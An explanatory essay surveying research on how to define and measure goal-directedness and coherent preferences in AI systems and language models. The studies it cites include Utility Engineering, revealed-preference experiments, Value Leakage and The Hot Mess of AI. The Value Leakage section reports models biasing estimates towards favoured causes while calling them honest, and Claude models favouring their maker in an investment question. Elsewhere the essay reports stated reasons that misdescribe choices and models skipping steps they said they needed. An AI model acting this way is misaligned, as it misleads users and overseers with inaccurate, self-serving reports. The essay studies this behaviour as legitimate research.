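Orseau and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule to calculate, from a system's behaviour, how likely it is to be an "agent" or a "device". They describe an agent by the function it optimizes and a device by how its outputs depend on its inputs. For example, suppose an object on a grid takes five steps to the right, towards some food. We initially consider it equally likely to be an agent that steps towards food 90% of the time or a device that steps left or right at random. The five steps have a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, if the object is an agent and 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, if it is a device. The probability that it is an agent therefore rises from 50% to about 95%.

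But the device might instead step right 90% of the time wherever the food is. The five steps are then equally likely under both hypotheses, and we would have to move the food to learn more. McGregor and colleagues also object, more generally, that the method assumes we already have well-defined classes of agents and devices.

### Pressure towards consistency

Grace accepts that an observer can find a utility function to fit any behaviour, but argues that the system may have preferences of its own that its behaviour doesn't serve. Her example is an assistant program that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than he could have had for $5.

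We could invent a goal that this behavior serves, such as talking to the gym's sales program for as long as possible. But if the assistant actually prefers its user to have more money and a better membership, and weighs the two differently from one comparison to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. Grace compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

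The pressure may also come from a system's makers, or from competition with less wasteful systems. Grace expects a system that responds to this pressure to stay much the same but become less conflicted. For example, a creature that is undecided whether a red ball is worth ten blue ones or fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. Grace thinks such a system will usually become more goal-directed in the ordinary sense, because it wastes less effort working against itself.

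Her claim is about what is likely, so Shah's construction doesn't refute it. But it is hard to say how strong the pressure is. Grace notes that people still choose inconsistently in Allais's case, although humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become more coherent. The creature undecided about red balls is also like the vet with her range of weights. If it followed Thornley's rule, it could keep a range of acceptable prices without ever trading itself into a loss, so it might have little reason to settle on twelve.

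In the discussion of her essay, Grace says a system has goals *weakly* if some outcomes sometimes affect its decisions, and *strongly* if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She and Shah agree that pressure towards consistency could turn weak goals into strong ones, and that it probably has no effect on a system with no goals. Neither claims to know how strong the pressure is for systems in between.

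### What a goal inside the system would be

Grace's argument requires preferences to be distinct from behaviour. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objects in the same discussion that nobody has satisfactorily explained what such preferences are. Grace suggests that something inside a system counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo points out that this again defines preferences by behaviour.

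Ngo compares utility to health points in computer games. A character dies when its health points fall to zero, and one could prove theorems about health points, such as that it is always better to have more. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that such a number would be very useful to doctors deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said it would be a poor guide to building an artificial liver, because the designer would need to understand cells and tissues. He thinks that understanding goals similarly requires understanding how concepts, instincts and desires work together, and that talking about utilities can distract us from this.

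The parked cars show that two systems that behave alike can really differ inside, but we can understand that difference only because we already know what a person is. It is much less clear what to look for inside a single mind. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss research which found that mouse brains track progress through a task and need not represent the goal explicitly. The same pattern of progress can lead to several different outcomes.

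Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to detect goals inside artificial neural networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to predict each network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because the same goal can be implemented in too many ways. The result is weak evidence for this. Networks with the same structure that have learned different tasks must have different weights, so the experiment shows only that this method didn't find the difference.

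### Scoring a mouse

Even if we can't yet look for goals inside a system, we may be able to measure how well a goal predicts the system's behaviour. Matt MacDermott and colleagues propose one such measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They define a system as directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is optimizing that function.

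The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see which side it is on. We can calculate the mouse's score in four steps.

1. Choose a utility function over outcomes. Here, getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.
2. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does. Here each of these policies goes towards the cheese with some fixed probability *q*.
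3. Use each policy to predict the mouse's moves. Score a prediction by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the move the mouse made, and keep the policy with the highest average score.
4. Subtract the average score of a random guess, which is ln(1/2), or about −0.69.

With more decisions, we add up the scores. If π is the agent's actual policy and *n* is the number of options at each decision *d*, then

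goal-directedness = the maximum, over the policies π′ from step 2, of the average under π of Σ [ln π′(*d*) − ln(1/*n*)].

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction is *q* = 0.8, which has an average score of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Subtracting −0.69 gives 0.19. The unit is the nat, which is like the bit but uses natural logarithms. A more confident prediction of *q* = 0.9 would give only 0.15, because its score is so low when the mouse goes away from the cheese.

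| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% (at random) | 0 |

The score measures how much evidence the mouse's behaviour provides that it is pursuing the cheese, not how badly it wants the cheese. A mouse that makes ten such choices and always goes towards the cheese could score 6.9, although it may be no hungrier than one that makes a single choice.

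The measure also avoids Shah's trivial function, as long as the outcomes we choose don't include the agent's own actions. If utility can depend on those actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues warn that we would therefore learn little from scoring a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots, on how well it pursues the text it produces.

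They tested the measure on a simulated agent crossing a windy grid beside a cliff. When they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell, as expected. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The agent's score on the real goal fell, because many more policies now did well on it and success was therefore weaker evidence of trying. But when they searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The agent was heading for the nearest target squares, so it looked as though it wanted only those, which was a narrower goal than the one the researchers had given it.

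The measure also can't always distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. Suppose a mouse wants to be full, and its moves affect its fullness only through whether it gets the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in cases like this the mouse must score at least as high for pursuing the cheese as for pursuing fullness. To learn that it wants the cheese only to get full, we would have to change the situation, for example by feeding it first.

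### Willingness and ability

A low score could mean that the mouse doesn't care about cheese or that it has a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these possibilities. They define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

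(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

A score of 1 means that the agent does as well as it can, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

For example, suppose two models have to build the tallest tower they can from two blocks, and choosing the blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. Both build towers that average 16 cm. The first can measure blocks well enough to reach 17 cm. It scores 0.5 because it gained 1 cm over random choice, out of a possible 2 cm. The second measures badly and could not have exceeded 16 cm, so it made full use of its ability and scores 1.

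To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested its skills separately. They asked it to estimate the height of a single block with a measuring tool whose readings varied slightly. They then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it made errors of the same size but always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, and sometimes the program replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia.

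They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks. Most did not use their full abilities, even on these modest tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

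Goal-directedness differed from skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar when the researchers knocked down a tower to see whether the model would rebuild it. In a separate test, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not enough to close the gap.

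The consistent order suggests that the test measures something about the models and not just about one task. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and these models belong to an earlier generation. The method also assumes that a model tries harder on small tasks than on large ones. Otherwise, the small tasks would underestimate its ability. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in their instructions. If a model's developers had trained it to finish quickly, it may have stopped measuring because it was also pursuing that goal.

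### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their first example is a mouse that wants cheese in a maze that has none. Every route is equally good for the mouse, so its search looks the same as aimless wandering. They acknowledge in a footnote that MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every mouse in this maze a 0. But 0 is also the highest score possible there, so it doesn't show that the mouse isn't looking for cheese. This is true, but MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a lack of evidence for a goal need not mean that the goal is absent. A better test of whether the mouse wants cheese would be to put some in the maze.

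In the next example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. If we record only that it falls in, the mouse can't affect the outcome and scores 0. But if we also record the side from which it falls in, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 for "wanting" to enter from the left. The mouse behaves the same way in both cases, so the difference in score comes from how we described the outcome.

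The same difficulty arises with ordinary goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheese, any food or an end to its hunger, and it may want this now or be willing to wait. It may only be looking for something yellow. We can distinguish some of these possibilities by offering it mozzarella or a yellow sponge, but we can always describe the goal more finely. This mattered in practice for the agent beside the cliff, because the best-fitting description of its goal was too narrow.

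Adding a second mouse causes another problem, because the measure assumes a single agent whose surroundings don't respond to its reasoning. Suppose two mice are racing for the cheese, each can see what the other does, and one of them moves away from the cheese. The other has to judge whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and the rival's move may depend on what it expects the other mouse to conclude. Game theorists have methods for several agents, but the observer has to assume in advance whether the mice are cooperating or competing, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

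Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such metrics measure only how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They accept that the metrics can still be useful, and suggest that researchers study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations.

They are right that a score depends on the observer's choice of outcomes and utility function. But once the observer has chosen these, the mouse's behaviour determines the score. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 for pursuing cheese, regardless of anyone's opinion about the mouse. Their examples are therefore better evidence that a mouse has no single score for goal-directedness in general than that its score for a particular goal is a matter of opinion. The case of the two mice illustrates a different problem, which is that a score can be hard to calculate.

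### Predicting choices in a second setting

Several of these disputes depend on what happens when the situation changes. We can't distinguish an agent from a device that always goes right until the food on the grid moves. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation might also separate "true" goals, which keep predicting behaviour, from spurious ones that happened to fit in one setting.

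Suppose the cheese has always been under a lamp, and the mouse has gone there 80% of the time. "It wants the cheese" and "it wants to be near the lamp" both score 0.19. Then we move the lamp to the side opposite the cheese and keep both predictions, so the first still gives an 80% chance of going to the cheese and the second an 80% chance of going to the lamp. The mouse now goes to the cheese 75% of the time.

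| Fitted goal | Score in the first setting | Score of the same prediction in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Lamp | 0.19 | −0.57 |

The first prediction still does better than a random guess, while the second does much worse. An observer could avoid negative scores by refitting his predictions each time, but that repeats the mistake of the objector who gave the vet a new weight whenever the old one failed. Shah's trivial function fails this test because nobody can use it to predict an agent's behavior in a new setting without already knowing its policy there.

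The test can also mislead us if the mouse can't smell the cheese in its new place. The mouse may fail to find the cheese while wanting it as much as ever, so we need to check its abilities separately, as Everitt and colleagues did. Success in a second setting also doesn't show that we have found the agent's one real goal. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an observer could identify a goal from behaviour alone only if the observer could see everything relevant and design new environments, and the agent maximized its utility perfectly and generalized perfectly to those environments. These conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

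The test requires less, since it only compares one proposed goal with its rivals and with a random guess. If the goal passes, someone who shares Dennett's view can attribute it to the agent for that reason alone, while Ngo could still ask what inside the agent produces the pattern. Both would expect that, once the council widened the road, the function would fail for the courier who followed her colleague's habit. With a language model, a researcher could ask a series of questions about which outcomes it prefers, fit a utility function to its answers, and check whether the function predicts what it does in a task where it has to act.

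## What experiments on language models show

Many researchers have asked language models which outcomes they prefer and fitted utilities to the answers. A few have also checked whether such preferences predict what a model does when it has to carry out the task it picks, play a game or give advice.

### Utilities fitted to answers

The best-known study of what models say they prefer is *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety. They described two outcomes at a time to a model and asked which it preferred. The outcomes included a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak. They sampled the answers independently, so a model could not stay consistent by looking back at its earlier choices. Then they checked whether a single utility function fitted all the answers.

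A model often answers the same question differently, so the function has to predict how *often* the model picks each outcome. In one standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of picking outcome *i* over outcome *j* are e raised to the power *u*(*i*) − *u*(*j*), where *u* is the utility. Suppose a language model picks a kayak over a mug three times in four (odds of 3 to 1), and a mug over a pencil three times in four. If one function covers all three objects, the odds of picking the kayak over the pencil must be 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, so the model should pick the kayak 90% of the time. If it usually picks the pencil instead, its preferences are cyclic, like the fruit trader's, and no utility function fits. A good fit is hard to get when there are many outcomes, because 100 outcomes form 4,950 pairs but have only 100 utilities. Shah's function, by contrast, needed a separate entry for every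 twitch.

Mazeika and colleagues found a high degree of coherence, with more in more capable models. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models, and that adjusting outward behaviour may not be enough to steer them. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval* adds that the finding challenges the view that a model's outputs merely reflect biases in its training data. That inference is weak, because a model that had learned from its training text how people usually rank outcomes would also answer consistently, and a more capable model would presumably learn this better. Coherent answers probably have a common source, but we can't identify it from their coherence.

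Other researchers have criticised the method. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the outcomes were abstract or unrealistic, and that the models never faced the consequences of their answers. People's stated preferences often differ from what they choose when something is at stake, and the same may be true of models. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) objects to forcing a model to pick one of two options, because the pick may reflect a strong preference, indifference or uncertainty.

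Forced choice is common in experiments on people, and the statistics allow for indifference. If a model picks each of two outcomes half the time, the fitted function gives them the same utility. But the vet's choices between her two job offers could also split evenly if she were forced to choose, and the function would then represent her as indifferent when her preferences are incomplete. To tell indifference from incomplete preferences, researchers would have to make one option slightly worse, as in Gustafsson's test.

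### Choices with work attached

Wang and colleagues tried to address the first criticism by requiring a model in each trial to name one of two options on the first line of its response and then carry it out. They tested twenty models from ten providers, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Options | Choices per model | What models tended to pick |
|---|---|---|
| A task, or the same task at twice the length | 900 | The shorter version, more often for tedious work such as sorting words than for creative work such as inventing metaphors |
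| Two questions like those people post on the website Quora | 900 | Invitations to reflect, then requests to explain a concept; seldom ethical judgements or product recommendations |
| Two professional tasks from different industries | 720 | Scientific and technical work over real estate |

Some of these preferences were strong. With the Quora questions, a model would typically pick its favourite kind over its least favourite 97% of the time. Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues think that training does not easily explain many of the preferences, since companies presumably want their models to do tedious work willingly. The researchers had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training, so they couldn't check where the preferences came from.

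Wang and colleagues let each model write twenty essays about anything it liked, and another model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative". They then used a language model to create twenty questions that would elicit similar writing, and mixed these invitations to reflect with 180 real questions. Nearly every model liked the twenty invitations best. The models' free writing therefore predicted which questions they would choose to answer.

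Writing style may explain part of this result. A program wrote all the questions of this kind, people wrote the rest, and the models generally preferred well-written questions. The models' preference for reflection also did not extend to every kind of free time. When Wang and colleagues gave them web search and a computer to use as they liked, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

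The study partly confirms that more capable models have more coherent preferences. On the Quora questions, cycles were rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67. However, some of the weaker models strongly tended to pick whichever option was in a particular position. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for the Quora questions. For the professional tasks it was only −0.25 across thirteen models, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to include all the models because they consider cyclic choices incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable if we only want to describe the choices, but a model that stops always picking the second option has become better at attending to the options and has not necessarily acquired more settled values.

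It is also somewhat unclear how much was at stake. To save money, Wang and colleagues cut off the professional tasks after 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), although the models had no information about this limit when they chose. Having to do a task is a consequence for a model only in the sense that it then does the task. The experiment doesn't establish that sorting a longer list of words is a burden for a model, as it would be for a clerk.

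Even a strong and stable preference of this kind is not a final goal. Someone may always choose washing dishes over drying them, yet never look for dishes to wash. If she wanted to wash dishes for its own sake, we would expect her to try to do more of it or give up something else for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), cited by Wang and colleagues, tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. A clear effect would have been evidence that models work towards what they prefer. The lack of one is weaker evidence that they don't, because the incentives may have been poor.

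### When a model may decline to choose

Mahajan and colleagues studied how much the form of the question affects the match between a model's general values and its choices in particular cases. They asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, drawing the pairs from a list of sixteen that included truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They also gave the models 3,000 short dilemmas in which two possible actions favoured different values. They ranked the sixteen values from each set of answers and compared the two rankings using a correlation that is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed.

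| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must pick one | Must pick one | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must pick one | Much higher in general; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

Mahajan and colleagues call the choices in the dilemmas "revealed" preferences, but the models only said what they would do. The table therefore compares the models' general statements with their statements about particular cases, and both could differ more from what the models actually do than they differ from each other. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier study, in which Gu, Wang and Han (2025) told a model that it controlled a runaway trolley and treated its answer as a real choice.

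The numbers rise in the second row because Mahajan and colleagues left "equal" and "depends" answers out of the ranking. When the models were free to give these answers about the values, they did so at least 48% of the time, and some always did. A model forced to pick between two values that it hardly distinguishes picks almost at random, so removing such picks leaves the comparisons on which it has a clear preference. These preferences matched the models' choices in the dilemmas fairly well.

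The fall in the third row is harder to interpret. A model that declined to choose in 95% of the dilemmas would leave only 150 choices for ranking sixteen values. Mahajan and colleagues accept that the correlation is unreliable in such cases. A correlation near zero may therefore mean only that the models rarely chose, not that they acted against their values.

Answering "depends" doesn't always mean that an agent lacks a utility function, either. If asked whether speed or safety matters more, the courier could sensibly say that it depends on how much of each is at stake, even if she had an exact utility for every possible delivery. If she gives the same answer to a dilemma that describes both actions and their results, that is better evidence of a gap in her preferences, though the dilemma may have left out a fact she needs.

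The form of the question also affects whether more capable models look more consistent. Mahajan and colleagues had capability scores for sixteen models. Among these, agreement between the rankings rose with capability under the second row's method (a correlation of 0.58), but had no clear relation to capability when models had to pick every time. Researchers who claim that coherence grows with capability should therefore specify what kind of coherence they mean and how they asked about it.

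In a final experiment, Mahajan and colleagues put a model's own ranking of values into its standing instructions before it met the dilemmas. Agreement between the ranking and the model's choices often fell. It fell consistently for the Claude models, while a few small models improved modestly. If the ranking had already guided the choices, the reminder should not have reduced agreement. The rankings may therefore describe a tendency in the models' answers without being something the models use to choose.

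### The reason a model gives

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the reasons models gave for particular choices with attribute weights inferred from the models' earlier choices. They tested four models, each with and without extended reasoning, on pairs of drugs, public policies or pieces of software. Each option had four attributes marked low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all four. The model had to pick one option and name the attribute that had mattered most.

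For each model, Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to estimate the weight it gave each attribute. Suppose the weights for drugs are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety, 0.6 for durability and 0.4 for adherence (how well patients keep to the treatment). Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy and durability, one level worse on safety, and equal on adherence. A's net advantage is 1.5 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 1.1, which the formula converts to a 75% chance that the model picks A. Efficacy contributes most to that choice, so if the model picks A and says durability was the deciding factor, its stated reason doesn't match the fitted weights.

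On 100 new problems, the weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. The attribute that a model named matched the fitted one in only 61.0% of cases. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the border on a drug's label, so they were not naming attributes at random. Some of the mismatches arose because two attributes were nearly tied. In the quarter of cases where the leading attribute was furthest ahead of the next, only 11% of the stated reasons failed to match.

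Freedman and Toni then tested which account better identified what affected the choice. In 314 cases where the stated and fitted attributes differed, they removed the information about one or the other. Removing the fitted attribute changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the stated one changed it in 36.0%.

We could run the same kind of test on Davidson's man who exercised, by taking away his doctor and seeing whether he still exercised. For the models, the results support the reasons inferred from past choices more than the reasons the models gave, though not overwhelmingly, since the stated attribute also made a difference in over a third of the cases. All the problems were artificial comparisons of the same general form. The weights predict a model's next choice between two drugs, as fifty deliveries predict the courier's fifty-first, but Freedman and Toni did not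 test whether a model that weights efficacy heavily in these tables would also do so when advising a patient.

### When the outcome affects the answer

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences that affect what a model does when the user has asked for something else. In one experiment, they asked models how much they liked various human leisure activities. In separate conversations, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models more often picked the activities they had rated highly. The bias persisted when the models could consult a clock to make a random choice. For these models, a stated preference did predict behaviour in a second setting, where it should have played no part.

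In another experiment, a user asked for an accurate estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that he and a friend had a bet, and would give money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Betley and colleagues then swapped the two causes, kept the threshold the same, and compared the answers. Most models' estimates shifted to some degree towards the side that favoured the good cause. In one case, the money would go to the good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million and revised this to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing the estimate as honest in its reasoning.

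Betley and colleagues often infer a model's values from the same behaviour that the values are meant to explain. This could make the explanation circular, but they also predict that the bias will change direction when the rule is reversed, and that prediction could fail. It is less clear whose wishes the model is serving. In one transcript, a Qwen model reasoned that the *user* wanted the money to go to the good cause. If an estimate moves in the predicted direction for that reason, it is evidence that the model is trying to please the user, not that it holds the value independently.

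The finding that comes closest to showing a goal is from an experiment in which Betley and colleagues had models carry out a money transfer. The models put more effort into completing it when they favoured the recipient. Working harder to bring about an outcome is more like wanting it than speaking in its favour is. Because effort varied with the recipient, a researcher who measured a model's persistence on one transfer could misjudge its persistence on another. But the experiment was exploratory and needs repeating, and it doesn't show whether the model favours the recipient's gain for its own sake or as a means to something else.

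These effects were often small, and they varied between developers. When a user asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst and mentioned a possible investment, Claude models gave a lower probability if the investment was in Anthropic, which makes them, than if it was in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias. Betley and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude models. A model's answers may also stay the same because it has no preference between the outcomes.

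### From questionnaires to games

The most direct comparison between preferences in two settings is by Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They fitted the same kind of utility function to a model's answers in fifteen economic questionnaires and to its moves in three games, and asked whether the results agreed. Apart from a constant that sets the scale, the function is

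*U* = *m*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *eE*

where *X* is the model's own earnings, *Y* its partner's earnings and *E* the effect on the environment. The weights *m*, *q* and *e* measure how much the model cares about money, about the gap between the players and about the environment. The number *a* measures altruism. It is 0 if only the model's own money counts, and 0.5 if its partner's money counts equally.

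A player may make a poor move because of carelessness or a failure to plan ahead, rather than because of its values, so Abels and colleagues estimated several other quantities together with the weights. These included how reliably the model picks the move with the highest expected utility, how often it looks only one round ahead, how much it discounts later rounds and how inclined it is to repeat its last move.

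One study tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B on 500 versions of each of three games. In the public goods game, both players receive ten tokens (units of money) a round and decide how many to contribute. In the second game, both may lose part of what they have kept if together they contribute too little. In the third, they draw on a shared resource that collapses if they take too much.

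When the models had no instructions about what to value, their questionnaire answers differed from their choices in the games. In the questionnaires, all three models valued their partner's money about as much as their own and gave a lot of weight to the environment. In the games, they showed almost no altruism and cared much less about the environment. They showed only slight concern about the gap between the players in both.

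A difference in fitted weights matters only if it leads to different acts. Suppose that in the public goods game each token a player contributes returns 0.6 to her, a net loss of 0.4, and gives 0.8 to her partner. Leaving aside inequality and the environment, a player with an altruism of 0.5 gains 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 utility per token, so she should contribute all ten. A player with an altruism of 0 should keep them all. The break-even altruism is one third, and the two sets of estimates fall on opposite sides of it.

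Abels and colleagues checked the predictions against the last round of each game, when a player has no later rounds to plan for. In every game, all three models still earned more for themselves than the questionnaires predicted, so poor planning over several rounds can't explain the difference. The models may have taken a questionnaire about sharing as a cue to be generous and a game as a cue to win. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so they can't tell how much of the difference was due to wording.

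Abels and colleagues also gave the models instructions describing 23 sets of priorities, such as caring only about the environment. They then used the preference function fitted in one game, without adjustment, to predict moves in another. Its predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of an ideal planner that followed the instructions perfectly. The exceptions were mostly small and involved predictions to or from the game with the shared resource.

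This is good evidence that behaviour in one game can predict behaviour in another, but the model had the same instructions in both games. Some of what carried over must have come from those instructions rather than from any lasting preference of the model. The effect of an instruction also varied between games. A model told to care only about the environment should have an environmental weight of 1. The average estimate was 0.99 in the game with the risk of loss and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the game with the shared resource. The partners were also scripted, the model knew the script, and no game lasted more than five rounds.

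The preferences inferred from a model's choices can shift with much less detailed instructions. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) had models choose hotel rooms for a user and estimated from 240 choices how much they would pay for things like a harbour view. The amounts rose when the user was on a business trip at the company's expense or had chosen expensive rooms before, and fell when the user was a student on a tight budget. An assistant ought to respond this way, and the model may still have a stable goal, which is to book what the user would want. But treating the amounts as the model's own taste in hotels would predict its next booking poorly.

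### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

These studies all look for the preferences that best fit a model's choices. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines how consistent a model's errors are. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time, while what the paper calls a "hot mess" goes wrong in different ways on different attempts.

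To separate the two, they have a model attempt the same task many times. The *bias* is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and the *variance* is the average squared distance of its answers from their own average. The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Suppose the right answer is 100 and a model answers 99 half the time and 107 the other half. Its average answer is 103, so its bias is 3. Each answer is 4 away from that average, so its variance is 16. The average squared error is therefore 3² + 16 = 25, which matches the direct calculation, (1² + 7²) ÷ 2 = 25. Error-incoherence is the share of the average squared error that comes from variance, here 16 ÷ 25 = 0.64.

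| Answers when the right one is 100 | Bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 105 | 5 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 99 or 107, equally often | 3 | 16 | 25 | 0.64 |
| 95 or 105, equally often | 0 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| 98 or 104, equally often | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.9 |

The model in the last row is more accurate than the one in the second row and its answers vary less, but its error-incoherence is higher because its bias has shrunk even faster than its variance. So a rise in error-incoherence doesn't mean that a model has become more erratic.

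Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, fixing software, and answering questions about how an AI system should behave. They usually collected at least thirty attempts at each. For multiple choice, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities, and for software, they recorded which automated tests the repaired program passed.

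The clearest pattern is that, on every kind of task, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone could explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had markedly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

Reasoning for longer does not necessarily make a model inconsistent. When Hägele and colleagues let models reason more, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly, except in Sonnet 4. Perhaps an attempt runs long because the model has already made a mistake, while a larger reasoning budget lets it notice and correct mistakes. Hägele and colleagues suggest that error correction is the likely reason for the improvement, but they did not investigate the mechanism.

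Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions, and on the hardest it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, living things and organisations by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are only impressions, and something may look incoherent just because it does many different things.

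Averaging several independent attempts reduces error-incoherence because it divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. If we average four independent answers from the model that says 99 or 107, the variance falls from 16 to 4 and the bias stays at 3, so the error is 3² + 4 = 13 and the error-incoherence is 4/13, or about 0.31. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern when they combined up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to science questions. Averaging is less useful when a model acts in the world, because it often can't undo one attempt before making the next.

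These findings are compatible with the claim that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable, because the studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, tested whether a model's choices between pairs of options fit one ranking. Hägele and colleagues measured what share of a model's errors on a task varies from one attempt to the next. A capable model could rank a hundred outcomes without any cycles and still go wrong in a different place each time it tried to repair a large program.

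### Noise and goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when capable systems fail at complex tasks, they are likely to fail inconsistently, in ways that do not correspond to the pursuit of any stable goal. Their measurements support the claim about inconsistency better than the claim about goals. Most of the errors were wrong answers or failed repairs, and a model that has learned a false date can give the same wrong answer every time, which is bias, without pursuing a goal. A model can also have a stable goal and pursue it inconsistently.

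Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. In the larger networks, bias fell faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to keep to it over a long series of steps. On this reading, higher error-incoherence went with a better grasp of the goal.

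The researchers also believe that the training objective in the tasks they studied was close to what the developers intended. They expect that if a developer trains a model on a badly chosen objective, the resulting bias could come to dominate as the model becomes more capable.

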